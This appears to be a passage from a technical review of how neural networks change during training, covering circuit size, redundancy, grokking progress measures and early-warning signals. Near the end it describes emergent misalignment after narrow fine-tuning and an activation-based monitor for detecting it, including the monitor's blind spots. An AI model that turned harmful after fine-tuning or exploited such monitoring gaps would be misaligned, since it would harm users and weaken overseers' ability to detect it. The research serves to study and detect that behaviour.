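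Ji and colleagues measured the circuit's size by removing the model's components and restoring them one by one until the contrast recovered to 80 percent of its original value. This took 24 components at step 1,000, 22 at step 4,000, 16 at step 16,000, 17 at step 32,000 and 13 at step 143,000. The circuit therefore consolidated into fewer components, the opposite of a compact structure that forms early and later spreads.

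Some of this decline may reflect learning, since the model's bracket matching improved gradually over training, so the circuit of 24 components supported a weaker skill than the circuit of 13. The search also adds one component at a time, so it may miss a smaller combination. Circuits don't always consolidate, either. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit sizes on their four tasks sometimes stayed stable and sometimes fluctuated strongly, with no clear pattern by task or model.

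### Evidence for growing redundancy

Other studies report that networks become more redundant during training, though most of them measure neurons or image channels instead of attention heads. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, define two measures for a group of units X₁, …, Xₙ that carry information about an answer Y:

redundancy = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(X; Y) and vulnerability = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y | all other units) / I(X; Y).

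Here I is mutual information and X is the whole group. Redundancy is the average number of single units that can supply a piece of information. Vulnerability is the average number of units whose loss would make that information unavailable. If three units each contain the full answer, redundancy is 3 and vulnerability is 0. The two need not move in opposite directions. If any two of the three units can supply the answer together but no single unit can supply any of it, both measures are 0.

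Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits and applied the measures to three layers of five neurons each. Redundancy rose sharply in all three layers during the first epoch. It then dipped and rose again later in training in the two deeper layers, but settled at a lower level in the first. Vulnerability fell over training in every layer of every network. The later changes are better evidence of redistribution than the initial rise in redundancy, which is part of early structure formation.

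The finished networks were still vulnerable to damage. Removing one neuron lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 16.9 percent on average, depending on the layer. The remaining neurons may contain the missing information in a form that the next layer has not learned to use. Switching off one random neuron in a layer at each training step increased redundancy only moderately, but it cut that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold. Removing a neuron from the layer afterwards lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percent.

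In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) studied channels, the units of an image network that each apply one filter across the whole image. For each channel, they looked for the smallest group of other channels in the same layer that could predict its activity almost as well as all the others together. Across ten training runs of ResNet-18, the average group grew from 3.08 channels before training to 4.27 after 100 epochs.

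The growth in group size is better evidence that replaceable information spread out than that the network made more copies. An exact copy could replace a channel by itself, giving a group of one, so larger groups mean that a channel's substitutes are more widely distributed. In finished networks, removing channels with larger groups also tended to do more damage.

Evidence on attention itself is indirect. *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) measures an attention layer's redundancy by how well a linear formula predicts the layer's output from its input at the same position. This score rose from 0.52 to 0.72 between steps 10,000 and 300,000 of training GPT-2 from scratch. Attention therefore added less new information to each position, but the score does not measure whether one head could replace another. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) provides more direct evidence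 of duplication. After fine-tuning on the name task, a model compensated better for the loss of one name mover. The researchers suggest that the number of backup heads grew, but they did not establish this.

### Why redundancy can rise while the circuit shrinks

The size of the smallest sufficient circuit and the amount of redundancy measure different things. Suppose the correct answer contains two bits of information. Early in training, head A carries the first bit and head B the second. The network needs both heads, and redundancy and vulnerability are both 1. Later, each head carries both bits, so the smallest sufficient circuit shrinks from two heads to one. Redundancy rises to 2, and vulnerability falls to 0.

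A search for the smallest circuit that performs a function stops once it finds one, so it cannot detect a duplicate. Researchers could look for duplicates by deleting the first circuit and searching again among the remaining components. If a second circuit that could perform the function on its own appeared only at later checkpoints, the function would have been duplicated during training.

Ji and colleagues made both kinds of measurement on Pythia-1B. Using strings with four types of bracket, they removed the eight attention heads in layer 0 one at a time and then all together. If removing them together does much more damage than the separate removals combined, the heads can compensate for one another. The table lists these results with the circuit sizes from the strings with two types of bracket.

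| Step | Drop in contrast, all eight heads removed | Sum of the eight separate drops | Components in the 80% circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.27 | 24 |
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | – |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 17 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 | – |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 13 |

Up to step 32,000, the heads became more redundant while the circuit shrank. By the end of training, most of the redundancy had disappeared and the circuit was smaller still. With all heads in place, the contrast was almost the same at the last two checkpoints where both redundancy and circuit size were measured, 3.55 at step 32,000 and 3.54 at step 143,000. A circuit can therefore shrink while redundancy either rises or falls. Comparing the two measures is imperfect because the circuit covers the whole model and the redundancy test covers only one layer.

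It is also uncertain what the layer-0 heads duplicated. At the end of training, setting their outputs to zero lowered the contrast by 1.78 on a separate set of bracket strings, but replacing the outputs with their average at each position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of their effect on these strings therefore came from a fixed contribution that did not depend on the particular brackets. On natural text, replacing the outputs with their averages lowered the contrast more, by 1.69 from 13.16. The redundancy at step 32,000 may have come from several heads that could supply the same fixed contribution, rather than several that could match brackets.

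## Which measures track formation and which track redistribution

Measuring circuit size and measuring redundancy led to different conclusions about how bracket matching changed in Pythia-1B. Measures also differ in what researchers must know to compute them and in whether they change before or after accuracy does.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, applied several measures to the same runs, so the timing of the measures can be compared. They trained one-layer transformers on 30 percent of the sums modulo 97. The 29 networks that generalized all fit their training sums within 250 steps. The onset, when test accuracy first reached 95 percent, came between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

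Restricted loss, measured with only the key frequencies kept, had completed half its fall about 1,970 steps before the onset. Excluded loss, measured with those frequencies deleted, had completed half its rise about 1,030 steps before the onset. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many of a weight matrix's strongest directions they had to keep for the network's outputs to stay within 10 percent of the original. In three of the four matrices they tested, this count had completed half its fall 740 to 960 steps before the onset. The effective rank of the neurons' input weights fell fastest about 900 steps after the onset.

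The outputs therefore stopped depending on many directions well before those directions faded from the weights. Weight decay could explain the gap, because it multiplied the weights by 0.999 at each step. A weight that no longer affected the outputs would shrink to about 17 percent of its size in 1,750 steps.

Effective rank also fell for a reason unrelated to generalization. Random starting weights spread over all directions, and by step 4,000 weight decay had shrunk them to 2 percent of their original size. This lowered the effective rank to about 60 percent of its initial value in every run. Only the later fall distinguished networks that generalized, where it averaged 60 percent, from those that did not, where it was 15 to 23 percent.

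### Fourier Frequency Density and Fourier Coefficient Ratio

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, wanted progress measures for operations whose circuits nobody had worked out. They split a weight matrix, such as the embedding, into waves over the input numbers. For each of K frequencies, μₖ holds the cosine coefficients and νₖ the sine coefficients. Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the share of these that reach at least about half the strength of the strongest one of their kind:

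FFD = (1/2K) Σₖ [1(‖μₖ‖ > ½ max‖μ‖) + 1(‖νₖ‖ > ½ max‖ν‖)],

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An embedding with five strong frequencies out of 48 has an FFD of about 0.10. Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) measures the balance between cosines and sines:

FCR = (1/K) Σₖ min(‖μₖ‖/‖νₖ‖, ‖νₖ‖/‖μₖ‖).

It is 1 when the two are equally strong at every frequency and 0 when each frequency uses only one of them.

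In one-layer transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97, the measure that changed depended on the operation. FFD fell and FCR stayed high for addition and subtraction, while FCR fell and FFD stayed at 1.0 for multiplication. Both fell for ab + b, which combines addition and multiplication. For a² + ab + b², FFD did not change, and the network did not show delayed generalization. Where one of the measures fell, its curve bent at about the time accuracy leveled off, so neither is much use for predicting generalization in advance.

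FFD is sensitive to its cutoff at half the maximum. If one frequency has strength 1 and the other 47 have strength 0.49, FFD is only 0.02, although the 47 weaker frequencies hold 92 percent of the energy.

The multiplication network's apparent spread over all frequencies could come from the order in which the numbers are listed. Multiplication turns into addition when the nonzero numbers are listed as successive powers of a suitable base, which is called discrete-logarithm order. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 give the order 1, 2, 4, 3. The values +1, −1, +1, −1 in that order form a single wave. In natural order, with a zero for the number 0, they become 0, +1, −1, −1, +1. This list has equal strength at both ordinary frequencies and contains only cosines. For larger primes too, a cosine-sine pair at one discrete-logarithm frequency spreads evenly over all the ordinary ones, as pure cosines or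 pure sines. A multiplication network could therefore be highly concentrated in discrete-logarithm order and still have an FFD of 1.0 and a low FCR.

*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) provides evidence for such hidden structure. Sivasankar trained 60 two-layer transformers on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, averaged each neuron's activation over all inputs with the same answer, and measured the share of neurons whose averages had the same strongest frequency, adjusted for chance. With the answers in discrete-logarithm order, the modulo-97 networks that rose above 0.5 on this measure and stayed there for 500 steps did so an average of 1,237 steps before generalizing. With the same activations in natural order, the networks that met this criterion did so an average of 1,327 steps after generalizing, and 9 of the 20 networks never met it.

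### Spectral entropy

Measures that need no frequencies avoid the problem of order. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, the group behind the norm-separation delay law, used the variances of the last hidden layer along its principal directions. With pₖ as direction k's share of the total variance and d as the number of dimensions, the normalized spectral entropy is

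H̃ = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ / ln d.

Spectral entropy, H̃, is 1 when all directions vary equally and 0 when only one varies. It is the same measure as effective rank on a different scale, since the effective rank is d^H̃, where d is the number of dimensions. In the 128-dimensional transformers tested, entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start of training (about 44 effective directions) to 0.609 at grokking (about 19). It fell by another 0.039 by the end of training, to about 16 directions.

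Runs grokked at entropies from 0.584 to 0.654, with an average of 0.609. The paper presents this average as a critical threshold that every run crosses before it generalizes. But entropy falls during the long plateau, so a run that grokked at 0.654 had almost certainly not yet reached 0.609.

To find out what the falling entropy reflects, Truong and colleagues measured Fourier alignment in five runs. They took the ten directions with the most variance, found the wave that correlates best with each, and averaged the ten correlations. Alignment rose from 0.115 at the start to about 0.62 at grokking. Before grokking, the correlation between alignment and entropy averaged −0.82 and ranged from −0.86 to −0.76 across the runs.

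They conclude that entropy can reveal Fourier structure even when the right basis is unknown. The correlation is weak support for this, because any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions correlate strongly over time. Comparing the changes in entropy and alignment from one checkpoint to the next would be a better test.

Their counterexample shows that entropy can fall without any such structure. In an MLP trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold, while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps and Fourier alignment never exceeded about 0.05. Entropy measures how concentrated the activations are, and here they were concentrated in a way that didn't help with the unseen sums.

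Truong and colleagues also tried to prevent the fall in entropy by mixing 10 percent of another example's activations into each example during training. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, or by 8,300 when they also kept the size of the weights on its usual course. But mixing in unrelated examples multiplies the variance in every direction by the same factor, 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so it leaves the entropy H̃ unchanged and can affect it only by changing what the network learns. The delay may simply come from the noise that mixing adds.

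### Synergy and redundancy between neurons

Spectral entropy treats the layer as a whole and ignores how information is divided among its neurons. Information is redundant if several neurons each carry it, and synergistic if it is available only from a combination of them. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, used a quantity called O-information to find out which kind dominates. For n variables Z₁, …, Zₙ with entropy H, it is

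Ω = (n − 2)·H(Z) + Σⱼ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)].

If three neurons always carry the same random bit, Ω is 1, which indicates redundancy. If two neurons carry independent random bits and a third is active exactly when those bits differ, Ω is −1, which indicates synergy. No single neuron in the second group reveals anything about another, but any two determine the third.

Clauw and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 250 hidden neurons on 40 percent of the sums modulo 97. They sorted the neurons into ten groups with similar activations and computed Ω for every combination of groups. The lowest value served as the measure of synergy and the highest as the measure of redundancy. With a weight decay of 2, they describe three main phases:

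- **Feature learning.** Redundancy is high and synergy low, which they interpret as neurons separately picking up similar simple patterns.
- **Emergence.** Synergy rises quickly at the expense of redundancy, more groups take part in the most synergistic combination, and the test loss peaks.
- **Decoupling.** Synergy falls, redundancy rises, and test accuracy improves.

With a weight decay of 0.1, two further phases came between emergence and decoupling. Both quantities first dropped, then rose together.

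The late rise in redundancy is compatible with concentration over frequencies, even though it resembles a spread over components. When the same number of neurons share fewer frequencies, more neurons carry the same information. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, 433 neurons ended up sharing five frequencies. Researchers can therefore find both concentration and redundancy at the same late stage, depending on whether they count frequencies or compare neurons.

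The formula for O-information doesn't include the correct answer, so neurons can count as redundant because they share information irrelevant to the task. The measures of redundancy and vulnerability from Gutknecht and colleagues do include the correct answer. The sorting step used with O-information also puts similar neurons in one group, which hides the most obvious duplicates.

To test whether synergy matters for generalization, Clauw and colleagues took the most synergistic neurons from the emergence phase and trained them alone, with all others set to zero. With a weight decay of 2, this smaller network generalized in fewer epochs than the full one. But the remaining neurons did not do much worse when trained alone, so synergy did not clearly identify the neurons that mattered.

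Measuring larger models requires further shortcuts because the number of combinations grows exponentially. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), studies of language models compare attention heads or expert blocks in pairs. These comparisons can be misleading about the whole because, as Gutknecht and colleagues point out, two neurons may seem to depend on each other for information that the rest of the layer also contains.

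### Rank at the transition and rank at the end

Many of these measures are still changing when the network generalizes. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) examines what happens when researchers measure a network at that moment and treat the result as a property of the finished solution. The paper mostly uses the effective rank of the embedding, computed from squared singular values.

In the main experiments, Truong trained two-layer MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps. Each run kept the overall size of the weights fixed at a chosen multiple of the size that an unrestricted network has when it groks. Truong used nine multiples for addition and seven for multiplication, with six random seeds each. The transition is the first step at which median test accuracy reaches 90 percent.

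Two neighboring settings in the addition experiment illustrate the problem.

| Weight size, relative to an unrestricted network at grokking | Effective rank at the transition | Final effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | about 46 | about 42 |
| 1.05 | about 48 | about 12 |

At the transition, the two embeddings differ by about 4 percent, and the second seems slightly more complex. By the end of training, the first has 3.6 times the effective rank of the second. A researcher who stopped at the transition would conclude that weight size hardly affects the solution and would misjudge which embedding ends up more complex. The difference barely shows in accuracy, which levels off near 99 percent in the first setting and reaches 100 percent in the second.

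For the addition settings that compressed, effective rank at the transition was typically three to five times its final value, with a median of 3.3. It fell from about 50 to 7, a factor of seven, in the settings that generalized fastest, and from about 10 to 4 in the slowest.

Compression also finished long after generalization. Truong dates the end of compression to the first step at which effective rank has completed 90 percent of its fall from the transition to its final level. The median delay was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks took to generalize. With an 80 percent threshold, the delays are 11,500 and 10,500 steps. The 900 steps in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers mark the fastest part of the fall in a different matrix, not its end, so they don't contradict Truong's result.

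The overstatement was smaller in one-layer transformers, with a median factor of 1.34 for the embedding and 1.48 for the output matrix that scores the answers. It also appeared in MLPs trained with ordinary weight decay, which does not fix the size of the weights. Their median rank fell after the transition from 37 to 18 for addition and from 23 to 3 for parity, the task of telling whether a count is odd or even. In the same addition runs, two other measures were also too high at the transition, effective rank by a factor of 2.5 to 2.6 and the participation ratio by a factor of 2.2.

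A separate experiment tested what determines how much compression is left at the transition. If r is the effective rank, the share already completed is

(r_start − r_transition) / (r_start − r_final).

The share of compression that came before generalization was 0.66 in an MLP and 0.87 in a transformer without normalization. LayerNorm rescales each activation vector to a standard mean and variance. Adding it to the transformer, with no other changes, lowered the share to 0.25, so three quarters of the compression came after generalization. The direction of this effect is more reliable than its size, because the experiment used few seeds and stopped at 60,000 steps.

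Truong expected LayerNorm to delay compression by making the network insensitive to the scale of its activations. A control that normalized only the scale of the embedding's output had a share of 0.90, so this explanation failed.

### The measures compared

The table covers these measures and the main ones from earlier sections. Restricted loss, excluded loss, the output-based count and the first figure for effective rank come from the same transformers. The other timings come from different networks, so small differences between them mean little.

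| Measure | What it needs | What it responds to | When it moves | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | Known circuit, labels | Quality of the Fourier solution alone | Halfway about 1,970 steps before the onset | Formation |
| Excluded loss | Known circuit, labels | Reliance on the key frequencies | Halfway about 1,030 steps before the onset | Formation |
| Agreement between neurons (Sivasankar) | Activations, labels, the task's own basis | Share of neurons with the same strongest wave | 400 to 2,000 steps before generalization on average; usually later or never in the wrong order | Formation |
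| SAE-Track's progress measure | Activations, a dictionary for the final checkpoint | Similarity among a final feature's strongest inputs | Rises gradually in pretraining | Formation |
| Local learning coefficient | Weights, loss | Complexity of the solution | Rises as the loss drops in toy models | Formation of further features |
| Synergy and redundancy (Clauw and colleagues) | Activations | Dependence among groups of neurons | Synergy rises before test accuracy, redundancy along with it | Both |
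| Spectral entropy | Activations | Spread of variance over directions | Falls throughout the plateau, then slowly | Both |
| FFD and FCR | Weights, a chosen basis | Number of strong frequencies; balance of cosines and sines | Bend as accuracy levels off | Redistribution over frequencies |
| Output-based direction count | Weights, inputs to rerun | Directions the outputs depend on | Halfway 740 to 960 steps before the onset in most matrices | Redistribution over directions |
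| Effective rank of weights | Weights | Spread of the spectrum | Falls fastest about 900 steps after the onset; settles 10,000 or more steps after generalization in MLPs | Redistribution over directions |
| Top-k energy | Activations, meaningful axes | Concentration on coordinates | Rises during most of the gain in accuracy, then falls | Redistribution over coordinates |
| Circuit size | Labels, ablations | Smallest sufficient set of components | Often falls after the model learns the task | Redistribution over components |

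Most measures that isolate formation require knowledge of the solution, such as its key frequencies or a dictionary fitted to the finished model. Spectral entropy and effective rank can be computed for any network without this knowledge, but they don't show whether a representation is useful. Researchers studying a language model usually have only these general measures for the whole model, plus circuits for a few narrow tasks.

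### Choosing and checking a measure

Measuring in more than one basis helps because a flat curve may mean only that the basis is wrong. The level in an untrained network also depends on the basis, so a fixed threshold can favor one basis over another. For arithmetic modulo 97, the 95th percentile of Sivasankar's measure in untrained networks was 0.24 in discrete-logarithm order and 0.05 in natural order. Requiring the same rise above each baseline is fairer, and the measure still reached that rise first in discrete-logarithm order in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime.

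A deliberately wrong basis also needs checking. Sivasankar tested networks on other groups and found that the order in which the dataset listed the elements was often close to the correct order. Testing with artificial activations of known structure can reveal this problem beforehand, because they should score high in the right basis and low in the wrong one.

It helps to follow a metric until it settles, which in Truong's MLPs meant training for at least as long after the transition as before it. A metric can also plateau and then change again. With the weakest weight decay, one MLP's rank stayed near 22 after generalization, then collapsed to about 4 as the overall size of its weights doubled. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that generalize but later lose that ability, so test accuracy falls while training accuracy stays perfect. Measures such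 as weight size and activation sparsity track the original transition but not the later loss of generalization.

The final effective rank may also depend on the optimizer. Mehendale and Chopra continued training MLPs that had already generalized, varying only the small constant that Adam uses to avoid dividing by zero. Effective rank started at 115.1 and ended at 117.8 with the largest of four values and 94.7 with the smallest. Comparisons between networks should therefore hold the optimizer settings fixed.

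Every measure of spread should be paired with an ablation that measures changes in the outputs rather than in accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. In Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs, the number of directions needed to keep 99 percent of test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 shortly after the onset, while the number needed to keep the outputs within 10 percent stayed at about 122. The network still used nearly all its directions, but deleting some changed fewer answers because the gap between the top two answers' scores had more than quadrupled.

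Establishing that concentration causes generalization requires changing the concentration during training, so ablating a finished network can't establish this either. Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of a transformer's weights from the start of training by writing a matrix as the product of two thinner ones. Limiting the neurons' input weights to rank 32 barely changed the average onset of generalization, which was 14,350 steps compared with 14,100 for a product without the limit. Limiting the embedding's rank kept 15 of 20 networks from generalizing.

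The product with no rank limit is an essential control because writing the matrix as a product affects training by itself. In the MLP, this change alone brought the onset forward from about 12,500 steps to 1,700, and limiting the rank to 32 then delayed it to 4,100. Compared only with the ordinary network, the low-rank one would seem to learn three times as fast, even though the rank limit slowed it down.

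*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* applied the same kind of test to neural collapse, in which inputs with the same label merge into one point. Collapse appeared near the start of generalization, but networks generalized equally well whether training encouraged or prevented it.

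## Whether these dynamics warn of sudden behavioral change

Some abilities appear abruptly during training, and researchers would like to predict when. A warning could come from early structure that forms before the behavior appears, or from an existing representation that begins to redistribute shortly before the behavior changes. In small networks, early structure often forms first, and for one ability it gives a good forecast of when the ability will appear. The evidence that redistribution comes before a behavioral change is much weaker.

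### What counts as a warning

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets a standard for warning signals. The researcher defines an event, such as accuracy reaching 95 percent, and an alarm, such as an internal measurement crossing a threshold. Lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm to the event. The false-alarm rate is the share of event-free runs in which the alarm goes off. For a blind test, the researcher fixes every threshold, trains new networks and scores the forecasts once.

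A warning signal that appears long before generalization isn't necessarily useful. Suppose several runs generalize at various points between steps 5,000 and 50,000, and the signal appears at step 1,000 in all of them. It comes at least 4,000 steps early, but it doesn't help predict when a given run will generalize. If it also appears at step 1,000 in runs that never generalize, it doesn't help predict whether a run will generalize either. Memorization is a real signal of this kind. Across nine tasks, Sivasankar trained 179 networks that grokked, and all of them memorized their training data first.

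Howe therefore reports lead time together with the rank correlation between alarm times and event times, which is 1 if runs with earlier alarms always have earlier events. A high correlation alone isn't enough either, because a rule that detects the event while it is happening also ranks the runs correctly.

Some runs that show no sudden change would show one with more training, so an alarm in such a run may be correct. The most informative runs without a change are those the researcher has deliberately made unable to learn the ability.

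### Jumps that come from the score

Some jumps come from the way researchers score a model. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and only fully correct answers count. A model that gets each token right 50 percent of the time scores 0.1 percent, while one at 80 percent per token scores 11 percent and one at 98 percent scores 82 percent. Steady improvement on each token then looks like a sudden new ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this objection well known in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

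Accuracy can also hide progress on single tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, point out that a model can move the right token from last place among the 50,257 in its vocabulary to second place without any gain in accuracy. They followed a 125-million-parameter model as it learned to continue repeated sequences, and its accuracy improved slightly later than the average rank of the right token. But the average rank and the attention pattern of the best induction head also changed abruptly. Using accuracy as the measure therefore explains a small part of the delay in this case, but not the abrupt change.

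### Why some transitions give notice

Researchers in other fields have looked for early warnings of tipping points for decades. Most of their signals rely on critical slowing down, which *Noise-robust Contrastive Learning for Critical Transition Detection in Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes as a system recovering more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point.

A ball in a valley illustrates the mechanism. If the valley has curvature k, a small displacement x shrinks as dx/dt = −kx, so the ball recovers in a time proportional to 1/k. Under constant random pushes, the variance of its position is also proportional to 1/k. If the valley flattens and k falls from 1 to 0.1, recovery takes ten times as long and the variance is ten times as large.

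In a second-order transition, the system changes continuously and the valley becomes flat at the transition point, so both signs appear beforehand. In a first-order transition, the system jumps to a separate valley, which can become the deeper of the two while the current valley keeps its curvature. Recovery then stays fast until a chance push carries the system over the barrier. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) draws the same distinction and concludes that warnings based on slowing down don't apply to first-order transitions. The signs can still appear before a jump if the current valley flattens before it disappears, so whether a change is sudden does not determine whether a warning is possible.

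In the toy model of superposition, the network can settle in a local minimum where it arranges five features as a pentagon and outputs a constant guess for the sixth. Only a random push could move it from there to the hexagon, and no slowdown would warn of the change beforehand.

These ideas transfer only loosely to training. A network usually keeps moving toward lower loss instead of fluctuating around a minimum. The learning rate also often changes, so larger fluctuations may simply reflect larger steps.

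### Losses that fluctuate together

In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) look for examples whose losses rise and fall together. A new ability affects many examples at once, so they expect this pattern to appear among those examples before the average loss drops noticeably.

To apply the method, one chooses n probe examples and records the loss on each at regular intervals. For a sliding window of recent measurements, one then computes the covariance of every pair of losses:

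Cᵢⱼ = average of (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄ᵢ)(ℓⱼ − ℓ̄ⱼ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and ℓ̄ᵢ is its average over the window. This is cheap because it only requires running the examples through the network. Each eigenvector of C is a pattern in which the losses move together, and its eigenvalue λ gives the strength of that pattern. For the first few training steps, when there is no window yet, a second version perturbs the parameters at random instead.

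Hennick and Corlouer summarize the eigenvalues with two numbers. The spectral heat capacity V is their variance, and the participation ratio P is (Σλ)² / Σλ². The table shows a made-up case with four examples.

| Situation | Eigenvalues | Heat capacity V | Participation ratio P |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 4 |
| One direction leads | 4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
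| Another direction follows | 4, 4, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

If heat capacity spikes before the participation ratio rises, one direction changes first and others follow. If the participation ratio rises first, several directions loosen together, and one of them later becomes dominant. Hennick and Corlouer derive formal results for heat capacity as a warning signal, but they use the participation ratio only to describe the kind of transition under way.

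The heat capacity V and the participation ratio P are related by P = n / (1 + V/μ²), where μ is the average eigenvalue. When the overall size of the fluctuations stays the same, P falls whenever V rises. But V also depends on that size, so if every loss fluctuates twice as much, V increases sixteenfold while P does not change. A higher learning rate could have this effect without any new coordination, so an alarm based on V needs to control for the learning rate.

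The directions here are patterns of loss across examples, and a single pattern can depend on hundreds of features. A rise in this kind of participation ratio is therefore not evidence that the representation has spread, even though one direction leading and others following later resembles structure forming on a few features and then spreading.

Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on four transitions:

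- **Deep linear networks.** These networks have several layers but no nonlinear functions. They first turn toward a useful direction and then amplify it, and the losses fluctuate together before the amplification.
- **Grokking.**
- **The formation of induction heads.**
- **Emergent misalignment.** Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated topics.

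The heat capacity gave an early signal in all four settings with almost no tuning. But as Howe points out, Hennick and Corlouer report no lead times or false-alarm rates and do not compare the method with simpler signals. The tests also used transitions whose timing the researchers could establish separately, so they give little evidence of how often the heat capacity spikes when no transition follows. A skill that a network learns gradually would also make the losses on related examples move together.

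The choice of probe examples limits what the method can detect. If the probe set contains only arithmetic problems, a new tendency to deceive users will not affect the covariance. A random sample covers most of the variation in a small task, but for a language model someone has to decide beforehand which behaviors to watch and which examples would reveal them. Hennick and Corlouer compare choosing probes to choosing basis functions in quantum chemistry, where a bad choice can make a calculation miss a chemical bond breaking.

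### Detecting misalignment as it happens

Another study of emergent misalignment, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), measured how often its alarm went off in safe models. The researchers used four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each original model, they found seven directions in activation space for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A regression model, fitted on other datasets, used these seven numbers to estimate the share of misaligned answers. An estimate above 6 percent set off the alarm.

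On three new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0 percent of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the change in behavior or at the same time, but the count does not separate the two. Nghiem and colleagues fitted the regression to the current share of misaligned answers, not a future one, so the monitor's accuracy does not imply that it can warn in advance.

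One direction, mostly toward less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, explained 78.6 percent of the variance in the seven measurements across the calibration runs. Movement along this direction was not a reliable warning on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on insecure code and on subtle misinformation moved the activations about equally far along it, but 4.0 percent of answers were misaligned in one case and 29.2 percent in the other. The other directions were needed to distinguish the two cases.

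### The comparison with precipitation

Hennick has also compared the formation of features with precipitation, in which a solid forms from a solution. When silver nitrate and sodium chloride solutions mix, silver and chloride ions form tiny clusters, most of which fall apart. A cluster that happens to become large enough survives, which is called nucleation, and then grows quickly as more ions attach. Finally, the solid rearranges as ions move to better positions and small crystals dissolve while larger ones absorb their material.

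In Hennick's hypothesis, the weak, accidental detectors in a network early in training correspond to the clusters. Training amplifies the ones that reduce the loss most, and weight decay and noise later remove the rest. The learning rate divided by the batch size acts as a temperature. This would explain why large models need a warmup with a low learning rate. Large updates may destroy weak features before they can grow, as heat breaks up small crystals. But warmup has more ordinary explanations, such as the optimizer's poor estimates of gradient sizes at the start.

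The final stage of precipitation usually merges many small crystals into fewer large ones, so it resembles cleanup in grokking more than it resembles cases where a representation spreads across features.

The timing of new abilities also tests the hypothesis. If each ability depended on a single rare event, waiting times would follow an exponential distribution, and the longest wait in 30 runs would typically be roughly a hundred times the shortest. In 30 small transformers that Howe trained with different random seeds, the last to acquire induction took only 1.31 times as long as the first. Many clusters growing at once could produce such regular timing, so this result rules out only the simplest version of the comparison, and only for induction.

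### Signals before grokking

The oldest of these signals predicts whether a network will grok rather than when. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on half of the sums modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. How strongly the training loss oscillated during the first 400 steps largely predicted which settings generalized within 10,000 steps.

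This result may reflect the training settings more than the network itself. The runs differed in learning rate and weight decay, which affect both the oscillations and generalization and are known before training. The signal would be more useful if it could distinguish runs with identical settings. Notsawo and colleagues also note that large learning rates increase the oscillations without necessarily leading to grokking.

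In the revised version of the paper, Sivasankar withdraws two claims that had made synchronization, in which neurons share one frequency, look like a stronger warning. The first version called synchronization a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of the Fourier circuit. The evidence for causation came from changing the weight decay after synchronization, which never altered synchronization itself.

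In the new measurements, the time of synchronization was a poor predictor of when grokking would occur. In every task, memorization preceded grokking by longer on average than synchronization did. Within tasks, the rank correlation between synchronization time and grokking time was only 0.18. In eight of the nine tasks, the delay between the two varied more from run to run than the grokking time itself, so adding a typical delay to the synchronization time would give a worse forecast than using the average grokking time. Sivasankar suggests that the delay depends on how quickly weight decay removes the memorized solution, which agreement between neurons does not measure.

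*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures how well a network separates inputs with different answers. Its class-distance ratio is the average squared distance between class centers, divided by the average squared distance of inputs from the center of their own class. The ratio uses held-out inputs, so memorization can't raise it directly. A ratio of 2.5 times its value at step 3,000 serves as the warning of a coming rise in held-out accuracy. In eight transformers trained on multiplication modulo 97, the ratio reached this threshold 500 to 1,300 steps before held-out accuracy passed 95 percent, or 950 steps before on average.

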